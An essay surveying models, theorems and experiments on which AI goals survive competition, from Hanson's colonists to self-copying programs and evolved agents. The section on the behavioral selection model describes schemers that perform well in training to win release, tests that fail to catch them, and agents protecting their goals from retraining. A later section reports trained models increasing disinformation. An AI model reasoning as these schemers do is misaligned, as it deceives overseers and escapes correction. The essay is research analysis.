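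These results depend on the crackdown hitting all the resource-seekers at once. If each agent instead faced its own one-in-five risk every round, the losses would average out across the population and the resource-seekers would grow by about 10 per cent a round. Copies of a single AI model are unusually exposed to being hit all at once, because a test that detects one can detect them all, which gives defenders an advantage they lack against most pests.

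Selection can therefore favour restraint even if no agent foresees a crackdown, but only if crackdowns come often enough. In this example, the resource-seekers decline if a crackdown comes every fifth round, but grow by 11 per cent from each crackdown to the next if it comes every sixth.

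## Which goals survive competition: models and theorems

The calculations so far followed one trait, resource-seeking, and left out the agents' final goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, agents can have almost any final goal, but competition could still eliminate all but a few kinds. Economists and philosophers have modelled this, and they disagree mainly about whether agents that care about something other than growth can compete as hard as agents that care only about growth.

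### The fastest colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a space race in which the colonists who burn the most resources for speed come to dominate the frontier. Bostrom cited this model against Yudkowsky. Astronomers had earlier used selection arguments to reach gentler conclusions. Michael Papagiannis argued that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive its limits, so ethical and spiritual ones would fill the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman expected aggressive civilisations to destroy themselves with their own weapons before settling much of the galaxy. Hanson set out to replace such intuitions with economic theory.

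Hanson's colonists settle at a star, grow there and launch seeds towards other stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to land keeps it. Colonies differ in their values, make their own decisions and have been spreading for a long time. Suppose each generation of seeds travels a distance $x$, and a time $T$ passes between one landing and the next. The average number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is

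$$G = \frac{R}{C A},$$

where $R$ is the amount of resources the colony has for launching seeds, $C$ is the cost of each seed, and $A$ is the number it must launch for one to survive. Hanson shows that colonists at the very front move at the highest speed $x/T$ that keeps $G$ at 1 or more.

If two seeds from each colony survived on average, some colonies could launch fewer seeds earlier, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. Eventually these faster rivals would take the stars in front of the former leaders. The race speeds up until each colony at the front leaves only one successful descendant on average, however many seeds it launches.

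Colonists in this position will sacrifice a lot for a small advantage. If seeds face the same risk of destruction in every light year, making them twice as resistant reduces $A$ to its square root. A colony would therefore trade a trillion ordinary seeds for a million that are twice as resistant, or for a thousand that are four times as resistant.

Hanson concludes that colonists at the front will mainly value whatever keeps them there. If their descendants fall behind but keep these values, they will hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

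The conclusion about speed follows from Hanson's assumptions, but the conclusion about values requires a further assumption. A colony might travel at top speed because it values speed or because it wants to reach distant stars before its rivals and build something there, and a colony with either motive would keep up.

Hanson also says little about slower waves of colonists, who could use what the first wave left behind. A second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would reach about half as much space, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. Colonists with less frantic values could therefore hold a lot of territory without being at the front. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Seeds that flew much further at a time would go through only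 a few generations. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), Hanson says that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate.

### Agents that spend on what they value

The pessimistic scenarios in *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) don't need a frontier. One involves a population of uploads, which are computer simulations of human minds. An upload might hire a specialised arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of using its own abilities, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to make its personal decisions. More efficient rivals would outcompete uploads that insisted on doing these things themselves. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody was conscious.

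In Bostrom's other scenario the workers stay conscious, but the fittest do only dull, repetitive work. Humour, friendship, art and sport helped our ancestors survive, or at least did them little harm, but he sees no guarantee that this will continue. He offers both scenarios to undermine confidence that evolution naturally leads to better things, not as predictions.

People don't maximise their fitness. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible could donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, but few people want to. Bostrom explains this as a temporary mismatch between the desires people evolved and the world they now live in. Among minds that can copy themselves, the mismatch might not last long. Their numbers could double within days, whereas even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources far more slowly. Average income would then fall towards the minimum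 needed to survive, leaving little to spend on anything else.

Some activities that seem useless might survive competition because they signal fitness, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth, and future agents might pay auditors to inspect one another's abilities directly.

Agents that are outcompeted can die out, or they can survive with a shrinking share of total wealth. Suppose two groups of agents start with equal wealth, which earns 10 per cent a year. One group reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on art and friendship, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent a year. After 100 years the second group is more than 5,000 times as rich as it was at the start, but the first group is about two and a half times as rich as the second. After 500 years the second group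 owns only about 1 per cent of the total.

Bostrom thinks that even this milder outcome would be a disaster, because the growing group would use up matter and energy that others could have put to better use. He also doubts that it would stay mild. The richer group might steal from the poorer one, or get governments to pass laws in its favour. Some members of the poorer group, or their descendants, might gradually start to want growth for its own sake. And everyone might leave it to others to pay for preserving what they all value.

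He allows one exception. If the two sides fought, the more efficient side wouldn't necessarily win everything, because some of the art-lovers might ally with it early in return for a permanent guarantee of safety. But he thinks a single country that subsidised art and friendship would fall behind countries that didn't, so selection would continue among countries. Only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could prevent this.

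All of this assumes that people's values make them less fit. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge identifies the same assumption in Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In the example of the two groups, this means assuming that people who value art must keep spending resources on it while the groups compete.

### Patient agents with different goals

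Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, rejects this assumption, arguing that evolution doesn't really favour self-interest. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first started making people happy right away, the second would take all the territory. So the first will gather resources just as its rival does, or get others to help stop the rival, and use its share to make people happy later.

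Hanson's colonists could do the same. A civilisation that wanted happy people could send out seeds that did nothing but spread until they reached the last galaxies within range, and only then built cities. The seeds would have to carry this instruction, but they already need enormous star maps and designs for factories and spacecraft, so a few extra lines might slow them by only one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the distance between neighbouring stars. Error-correcting codes could protect the instruction from damage. Near the end of the race, when hardly any territory was left to win, these colonists could also stop burning resources for speed.

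Christiano gives two reasons why animals don't behave like this. First, animals don't usually plan backwards from a distant goal. Their behaviour comes from drives such as hunger and fear, so evolution could make them gather resources only by giving them drives that lead to it. Second, people can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation gradually takes on the values of the staff it hires. Machines might overcome both limits if they could plan far ahead and build successors with exactly the same goals.

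The first reason matters most for competition among AI agents. Suppose two agents start with equal computing power, and one calculates digits of pi while the other makes paperclips. Neither plans ahead. In every round, the pi-calculator habitually uses 30 per cent of its computing power on digits, the paperclip-maker habitually uses 10 per cent on paperclips, and both reinvest the rest. Each reinvested unit becomes 1.3 units by the next round. After ten rounds, the paperclip-maker has about 12 times as much computing power as the pi-calculator. Selection favoured one final goal over the other because the goals directly determined how much each agent reinvested.

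Now suppose both agents plan ahead and decide to reinvest everything until the competition ends. After ten rounds, each has nearly 14 times the computing power it started with, and neither has gained on the other. In the Price equation, the covariance between final goal and fitness is zero. So the better agents are at instrumental reasoning, the less selection narrows the range of final goals.

If all four agents competed together, the two planners would outcompete the other two. Selection would spread the ability to plan while preserving both final goals among the planners. A population whose resource-seeking was at first mostly unplanned could end up full of the far-sighted agents that Omohundro and Bostrom worried about, with goals nearly as varied as the orthogonality thesis allows.

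This depends on planners being efficient enough to win. Replying to a comment on his post, Christiano wrote that competitors unable to reason about the future seem weak in the long run, unless they can do something irreversible first, such as killing everyone else. The commenter then objected that a planner with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among other designs. An agent that hoards by habit, for example, uses no computing power to work out why hoarding is useful, so it could outcompete a planner indefinitely in a stable environment. Planners seem likely to win when conditions change and habits go out of date.

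A patient agent also needs the competition to end, or at least a point at which it can safely stop competing. If the pi-calculator begins calculating while its rival keeps growing, the rival may become strong enough to take everything it has. If it never begins, its final goal survives but has no effect on the world. It needs either a good defence or an agreement that its rival can't break. An enormous variety of goals could therefore survive selection without any agent being able to act on them.

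Christiano is more hopeful. He argues that selection favours patience, so people who care about the distant future will eventually have the most influence over it. He thinks most people's wishes for the distant future are fairly altruistic, even though their everyday wishes are not. He concedes that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence.

*Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, points out that fanatics can be patient too. In one example, 1 per cent of the population are patient people with roughly Christiano's values, 0.2 per cent are fanatics who spread their views somewhat faster, and the rest care only about the short term. The share with Christiano's values rises to just over 20 per cent, then falls as the fanatics take over. The critique also argues that people who care about the distant future may hesitate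 to act drastically for fear of doing lasting harm. People who care only about the next few years have less reason to hold back, but may still reshape institutions for centuries.

An agent's patience is not evidence that it has good values. If selection doesn't favor some patient agents' goals over others, the mix of goals after competition will resemble the mix among the patient agents that entered it. The goals AIs acquire in training therefore matter more, since later competition won't necessarily correct them.

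### Values that are costly to honour

Some values can't be set aside until the competition ends. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) discusses what Christiano has called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategies their rivals use. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false in important ways.

He distinguishes this from wasteful races. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so both could gain from an enforceable treaty. Similarly, an agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips would each have a use for a galaxy, so both would regret burning it to travel slightly faster and have reason to agree to slow down.

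Carlsmith contrasts them with "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as quickly as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy without regret to become 1 per cent faster. No treaty would appeal to it, because it already has what it wants. Its rivals would have to burn their own galaxies or fall behind. The size of this advantage depends on unknown facts about space travel and warfare. If a settled galaxy were easy to defend, slower agents could keep whatever they reached first.

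Agents with good values might also be at a disadvantage for several more ordinary reasons:

- They may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- The most competitive strategy may cause suffering that they want to avoid and their rivals don't mind.
- They may spend resources on making sure that their successors share their values.
- They may stop to think about whether they are making a moral mistake.
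- They may have to protect frail human beings.

The last of these matters most for AI risk. An agent that wants to create happy people in a million years can put all its effort into growth until then, but an agent that wants the people now alive to survive must provide them with food, water and clean air throughout the competition, or they will die before it ends. The reply from patience is therefore weakest for the goals that people would most like AI agents to have.

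Whether these values reduce fitness depends on the setting. An agent that refuses to cheat may gain partners that a cheat would lose, and one that protects people may keep customers. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that some of the asymmetries could help good values instead. Carlsmith also observes that competitiveness may not be a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, selection might preserve all three instead of just one.

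Besides eliminating some agents, competition could change the survivors' goals. An agent that seeks money as a means to something else might gradually come to want money for its own sake, and Carlsmith suspects that this would often be an advantage. The agent would not have to work out each time why money was useful, and would never be tempted to stop seeking it. Selection could therefore narrow goals even among agents that started out as planners. The strength of this effect depends on how much an agent gains by forgetting its original purpose, which could be very little for a capable planner.

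The effect of competition on final goals therefore depends on how agents pursue them:

| How the agent pursues its goal | Effect of the goal on growth | Likely effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| By habit or immediate drives | Large | Removes goals that use up resources |
| By planning a short way ahead | Large | Removes goals that reward early spending |
| By planning far ahead, with a goal that can wait | Almost none | Leaves the mix of goals much as it was |
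| By planning far ahead, with a goal that limits its methods | Depends on the cost of the limits | Removes the goal if the cost is large and lasts |

Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might have some value, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any mind that intelligent might be conscious. But he thinks a terrible outcome is likely enough that the best futures would require people to restrict competition, in particular by preventing agents with locust-like values. This also frightens him, because whoever enforced the restrictions could become a tyrant or halt progress.

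### Who survives in a market

Economists have proved theorems about competition between traders who can't rob each other. The theorems test an old idea that markets move wealth from people with mistaken beliefs to people with accurate ones. According to Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that this isn't always true. In their model, every trader follows the same savings rule. Traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their results in the next period eventually hold all the wealth, but if nobody does this, the best forecasters may not end up the richest.

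The logarithm matters because it penalises ruin. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any part of its money, at even odds, on a coin toss that it wins 60 per cent of the time. To maximise its average wealth, it should bet everything on every toss, but it would then have only about one chance in 27,000 of having any money left after 20 tosses. An agent that maximised the expected logarithm of its wealth would bet a fifth of its money each time and could never go broke. Selection would therefore favour the more cautious agent, even though betting everything yields more money on average.

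Real traders also choose how much to save, and this depends on their patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 values a benefit one period from now 99 per cent as much as the same benefit today. Sandroni found that when traders choose their own savings and have the same discount factor, accurate forecasters drive inaccurate ones out of the market.

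*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) allows discount factors to differ as well. Its main result is that in complete markets, where traders can insure against or bet on any event, a trader's long-run survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on other preferences such as risk aversion.

A simple case shows how this works. Traders A and B both have logarithmic utility, meaning that doubling their consumption always adds the same amount to their satisfaction. Their discount factors are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, and before trading starts they assign probabilities $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ to the exact course of events that later occurs up to period $t$. When each has made the best trades available, the ratio of their consumption is

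$$\frac{c_A}{c_B} = k\left(\frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}\right)^t \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B},$$

where $k$ depends on how much wealth they started with.

If A and B have the same beliefs, the last fraction is 1 and only patience matters. If A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.98, the ratio of A's consumption to B's grows by about 1 per cent each period, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in 100 periods and by 160 in 500. If they began with equal consumption, A would have about 73 per cent of the total after 100 periods and more than 99 per cent after 500. B's share falls because B chose to consume more at the beginning and less later.

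Patience can also make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin, and B knows that it is fair but A thinks it lands heads 55 per cent of the time. In the long run, this error reduces A's consumption relative to B's by about 0.5 per cent per toss, but A's patience raises it by 1 per cent, so A still wins. If A thought the chance of heads was 60 per cent, the error would reduce A's relative consumption by about 2 per cent per toss, and B would win.

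The formula does not include what the traders want to do with their consumption. If one wanted paperclips and the other wanted to help the poor, both would survive as long as they were equally patient and accurate. Markets of this kind select for accurate beliefs and patience, but not among other goals. This supports Christiano's argument, though the model assumes that traders have fixed preferences and secure property. The formula also lets us compare impatience with Carlsmith's costly values. If a moral rule reduced an agent's wealth by 1 per cent in every period relative to a rival without the rule, the agent would be at nearly the same disadvantage as B is from impatience, and after 500 periods the rival would have about 150 times as much wealth.

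An agent can be impatient even if its final goal concerns the distant future. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in each period that developers will retrain an agent to pursue a different goal, and that the retrained agent would spend its savings on the new goal. Savings are then worth less to the present agent, so it has reason to behave like a trader with a discount factor of 0.98. Agents whose goals are less likely to be changed have reason to be more patient. Competition may therefore favour agents that protect their goals, whatever those goals are.

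These results are less reassuring when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley show that other preferences can then affect survival, and that accurate forecasters don't always win. For example, a trader who wrongly expects a disaster and can't insure against it might save so much that it ends up richer than traders with accurate forecasts. AI agents would probably face incomplete markets, since nobody sells them insurance against deletion or a change in the law. Blume and Easley's later work shows that even in complete markets, a trader can meet the conditions their earlier papers found necessary for survival and still disappear.

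Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, prove that a firm that maximises its owners' profits can be bound to fail eventually. The owners prefer money now to money later. Once the firm's reserve reaches a certain size, an extra pound is worth more to them as a dividend than as protection against bankruptcy. They therefore do best to take out everything above that level, and a run of losses eventually uses up the reserve.

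Suppose a firm gains £1 million in 60 per cent of months and loses £1 million in the rest. It pays out any reserves above £5 million as dividends. Starting with £5 million, it is certain to fail eventually, after about six years on average. If it started with the same reserve but never paid a dividend, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of surviving for ever. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms would have kept more money than their owners' interests justified.

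This is close to what premise 3 of the general argument requires. The firms that last gather more resources than their task needs, even if nobody wants them to. An AI agent that kept part of its earnings might similarly outlast one that served its owner perfectly. But a very patient owner would also have chosen a large reserve, so the survivors need not have any particular final goal. The example also leaves out real owners' ability to dismiss a manager who never pays them.

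Even where selection among traders works, it can be very slow. Hongjun Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, finds that investors with badly mistaken beliefs can keep much of their wealth for hundreds of years. In the coin example, if A and B were equally patient and A thought the chance of heads was 51 per cent, A's consumption would take about 3,500 tosses to fall to half of B's.

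AI agents could place and settle bets much faster than people, so those with false beliefs might lose out quickly. Impatient agents would not necessarily lose out any faster, because a difference of 1 per cent a year in how two agents value the future stays the same even if they make a million trades a day. Competition among AI agents could therefore remove false beliefs within days but leave differences in patience, and the goals behind them, for centuries.

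### The same behaviour from different motives

In all these models, selection affects goals only through what agents do. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply this principle to training in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They divide an AI system into cognitive patterns, computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads the training process to strengthen it. Training a single model isn't strictly selection, but the same reasoning applies when developers choose between whole models.

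Consider a coding agent whose reward depends on how many tests its programs pass and how highly another model rates its work. Three very different kinds of motivation could earn it the highest possible score:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something else closely tied to being selected, such as influence after release.
- A schemer wants something that being selected would help it to achieve later. It might want paperclips in the distant future, and do well in training so that developers will release it.
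- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives that happen to produce the right behaviour together, such as wanting programs to pass their tests and wanting to sound helpful.

The motives developers intend may do worse than any of these. If some tests contain mistakes, an agent that sincerely follows instructions will sometimes lose marks for giving the right answer.

Suppose developers start with 1,000 candidate models, of which 700 want to follow instructions, as intended, 200 want reward and 100 are schemers. Because of faulty tests, the instruction-followers leave 10 per cent fewer copies than the others in each round of selection. After 20 rounds there are only about 85 instruction-followers for every 200 reward-seekers and 100 schemers. There are still two reward-seekers for each schemer, and more rounds of this selection would not change that ratio, because the two types behave the same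 way.

The starting mix therefore matters a great deal, and Mallen and Shlegeris list several things that could affect it. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely if training picks among goals roughly at random. Schemers also have to reason about why doing well in training will help them later, and training might favour models that skip this step. Current models still behave much as they did after learning to imitate human writing, partly because they never try some of the tricks that training would have rewarded. For this reason, Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect selection to push powerful AI systems all the way to the behaviour that scores best.

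Developers can try to expose the difference with new tests, such as credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, and the developers could then discard it. A schemer would refuse, because accepting might prevent its release. Using this test to remove all 200 reward-seekers from the example would leave 85 instruction-followers and 100 schemers, raising the schemers' share from about a quarter to more than half.

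The test is still useful because it removes one kind of unwanted model, but it can't show that the rest are safe. A schemer might fail other tests by mistaking a staged opportunity to cause harm for a real one. Mallen and Shlegeris think that such mistakes, and the temptation to take risks for its final goal, could make a schemer less fit than in the simple model. In the example, an extra test that caught a fifth of the remaining schemers in each round would reduce their number from 100 to about one after 20 rounds.

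*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026) emphasises that models that behave identically in training may behave very differently once they have real power. A reward-seeker might keep doing whatever earns approval, while a schemer might try to gain lasting power. Mallen also says that the original behavioral selection model omits an important possibility, that capable systems may reflect on their motives and change them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that motives can shift after release, for instance because copies of a model influence one another through shared records. An AI system that began by wanting only reward could end up with a long-term goal that nobody had tested for.

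Developers might avoid some of these problems by examining models' internal computations. They could then choose between models that behave alike but have different motives, which would narrow final goals more directly than competition does. Mallen and Shlegeris think a model's low-level computations would be harder to fake than its behaviour. But they warn that current methods may be too unreliable, because repeated selection could favour models whose computations only appear right under the method developers use.

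## Experiments with evolving programs and AI agents

The models so far rely on assumptions about how fast each kind of agent spreads. Researchers can also let programs compete on a computer and observe which ones spread. In the oldest experiments, programs copy themselves and nobody scores them. In others, researchers score the programs and build on the best. The newest experiments use agents based on language models, and their results are harder to interpret because these agents can reason. An agent may hoard energy because its ancestors spread by hoarding, or because it has worked out that it will need the energy later.

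### Programs that copy themselves

Ray (1991), a biologist, complained in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that the programmers of evolutionary simulations usually decided in advance which traits would succeed, so the simulated organisms were not free to "invent their own fitness functions". His alternative, Tierra, is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one hand-written program, the ancestor, whose 80 instructions only copied themselves. Random mistakes in copying provide variation. Every program gets turns on the processor. Once the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. Older programs generally go first, but making errors moves a program closer to deletion.

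Parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions. The ancestor locates parts of its own code by searching for short marker patterns, and a single mutation can turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring contain only those 45 and lack the copying routine. Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's code but not from running it, so the offspring can still reproduce by finding a neighbour's copying routine in nearby memory and running that.

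An arms race followed, in which some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites until a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could exploit them too. Other programs became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control, and the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyper-parasite instead. This drove the parasites extinct. Next, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats invaded the groups.

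Processor time and memory are the only resources in Tierra, so the hyper-parasites are good evidence that selection can produce programs that take resources from others without any planning. One of them differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions, which suggests cumulative selection rather than one-step sorting. But the parasites spread because they needed less to reproduce, with little more than half as many instructions to copy as the ancestor. When all programs get equal turns, selection favours short ones. Ray set no goal for the programs, but he did decide which lengths selection favoured, since he could change a setting to favour long programs or neither.

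Tierra is less informative about resistance to shutdown. A program could postpone its deletion by avoiding errors, but programs had no access to the reaper, so no mutation could disable it. Ray also designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation, because nearly any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Real software would therefore evolve much less easily through random changes.

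### Fast copying against robustness

Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written program that copies itself. As Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues point out in *Computational Life* (2024), it adds a standard set by people, giving more processor time to programs that carry out extra calculations.

Claus Wilke and colleagues used Avida to test survival of the flattest, the effect that Harris later applied to AI systems that design their successors. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), each of 40 ancestors founded two populations, which lived in identical conditions except that one mutated four times as often. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, a re-examination of the experiment, explains that the programs adapted to the lower mutation rate copied themselves faster. The researchers then made the two kinds compete at various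 mutation rates. At high enough rates, the slower kind always won, because mutations harmed it less.

A made-up example shows why the mutation rate matters. Program A makes three copies of itself each round and program B makes two. Any mutation ruins a copy of A, but only one mutation in ten ruins a copy of B. If 10 per cent of copies mutate, A leaves 2.7 working copies and B leaves 1.98. If 40 per cent mutate, A leaves 1.8 and B leaves 1.92. B does better once more than about 36 per cent of copies mutate.

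Below such a threshold, the fast copier wins, as *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* explains. Robust types don't always win at high mutation rates either. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports another digital model in which, in all but one pairing, fragile types beat robust ones that reproduced at a similar rate. But some evidence of the effect exists in neural networks. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* found that fewer mutations were lethal as self-copying networks evolved.

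None of these programs can reason, so selection has to explain the results, even where the slower copiers won.

### Self-copying from random code

Tierra and Avida begin with a program that can copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead began with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of strings, ran each pair as a single program and split the result back into two strings. The researchers did not score the programs, which could overwrite themselves and their partners.

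Self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. A single hand-written self-copier added to the mixture took over in 22 per cent of runs lasting only 128 rounds. Without it, a takeover happened in 3 of 1,000 runs of that length, which suggests that self-copiers were very rarely present from the start. Removing random mutation made little difference. The self-copiers arose mainly because the programs kept rewriting each other.

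Self-copying programs can appear and spread without anyone planning it. How easily they appear depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no self-copier appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself onto a neighbour, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds.

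The length of the shortest self-copier therefore seems to matter a lot, though Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have no general theory of this yet. If the same is true of AI agents, the size of the model may be a misleading guide to how easily self-copying could arise. A language model is billions of bytes long and won't assemble itself by accident, but an agent with a cloud account may need just one short command to start another copy of itself.

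In another Forth experiment, there was a trade-off between making many copies and making copies that last. The computer began running code at random points in one long memory, and starting in the middle of a self-copier usually caused an error. Successful self-copiers tended to have a long stretch of useless code before the working part. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this padding made errors less likely but also reduced the number of copies.

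People still influenced how the programs evolved by choosing the programming language. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter, the software that runs the programs, stays fixed. The programs could evolve new ways to exploit its rules but could not change them.

### Breeding better programmers

Random changes seldom improve ordinary software, but a language model can suggest sensible ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Boudry counts as breeding, depends on such suggestions. It started with one programming agent, made of a language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 steps, an agent analysed its results on programming tasks, proposed a new feature and rewrote its own code to add it. The language model stayed the same. New agents that could still edit code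 joined an archive, which supplied the parents for later steps.

The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Newer agents score far higher, but Zhang and colleagues' comparisons are still useful. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, a bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents but led to better agents. Keeping many lineages therefore contributed to the gains, in addition to the language model's choices about what to change.

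The improvements also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during evolution, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, they solved 23 and 33 per cent respectively. Traits stored in the code around a model can thus pass to later agents even if developers replace the model, which makes heredity in AI agents more plausible than if all traits depended on the model.

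Zhang and colleagues set all the criteria for success, and the agents couldn't edit them. The system favoured parents with high scores, but also those with few offspring, which held back any lineage that was multiplying quickly. It discarded agents that could no longer edit code but never deleted an agent for losing to its rivals, so agents gained nothing by being hard to remove. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that misalignment could grow over generations if the benchmark leaves out safety.

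The experiment modestly favoured agents that used more computing power. The evolved agents made several attempts at a task and used another model to pick the best. The score counted solved tasks but not the computing power used, so extra attempts helped as long as they fitted within a time limit. The agents used this computing power to solve the task, so this wasn't resource-seeking. But selecting agents for success without counting the resources they use may well produce agents that use a lot of them.

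Later systems give agents more control over how they change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides evolution by the productivity of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that systems called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives the agents more influence over which variants appear, but to take over the breeder's role, they would also have to control the tests or the choice of parents.

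### Warriors that converge

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share one memory and try to make each other crash. Ray thought such programs were unlikely to evolve. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write the mutations.

The scoring rule rewards both survival and the removal of rivals, because the warriors still running at each moment split a fixed amount of credit equally. Suppose two warriors compete for two points. If both survive to the end, each gets one point. If A crashes B halfway through, they split the first point and A gets all of the second, so A wins by 1.5 to 0.5.

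A warrior the language model wrote at the first attempt, without evolution, beat only 1.7 per cent of human-written warriors on average. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together these specialists beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written warriors, but a typical specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent. In the main experiment, each new warrior instead had to do well against its predecessors. Over successive rounds, the warriors got better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before, and one beat about 80 per cent of them.

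The researchers repeated this 96 times from different starting warriors. Over time, warriors from separate runs performed more alike against each opponent, but their code stayed as varied as before. This would be expected if competition narrows behaviour without narrowing what produces it. However, the convergence was weak and visible only in statistics over many runs. The experiment also can't settle whether competition narrows final goals, because warriors don't have any.

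The best warriors tended to start many parallel threads, each of which a rival had to stop. This growth made them hard to remove, which fits the third premise of the selection argument. But the top warriors used relatively little of the memory, and spreading through memory helped mainly those with few threads. Kumar and colleagues had also chosen to reward survival and the elimination of rivals, so it is not surprising that they got warriors good at both.

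Some warriors formed rock-paper-scissors cycles like those Carlsmith described. These cycles were 77 per cent less common when new warriors faced up to ten predecessors rather than only the latest one. Facing more past rivals seems to favour warriors that do well against many kinds of opponent.

### Competing for an audience

Language models can compete for people's approval as well as for memory. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model simulated an audience of 20 different people, who chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on only the winning messages. A second method, called text feedback, also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate model checked the messages for false or harmful content.

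In the results with text feedback, a win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Problem | Share of messages before training | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
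| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, the most striking change. One post raised a bombing's death toll from the 78 in the news story to 80. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the instruction did not cancel the effect of training. The advantage also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

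Other results are weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3 per cent gain misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often than before. The 14 per cent rise is also uncertain, because El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the rate did not change after training. The summary's election figures, 4.9 per cent more votes and 22.3 per cent more disinformation, come from two different models.

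El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18 and 19 per cent on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Whether deception helps an agent compete seems to depend on the audience.

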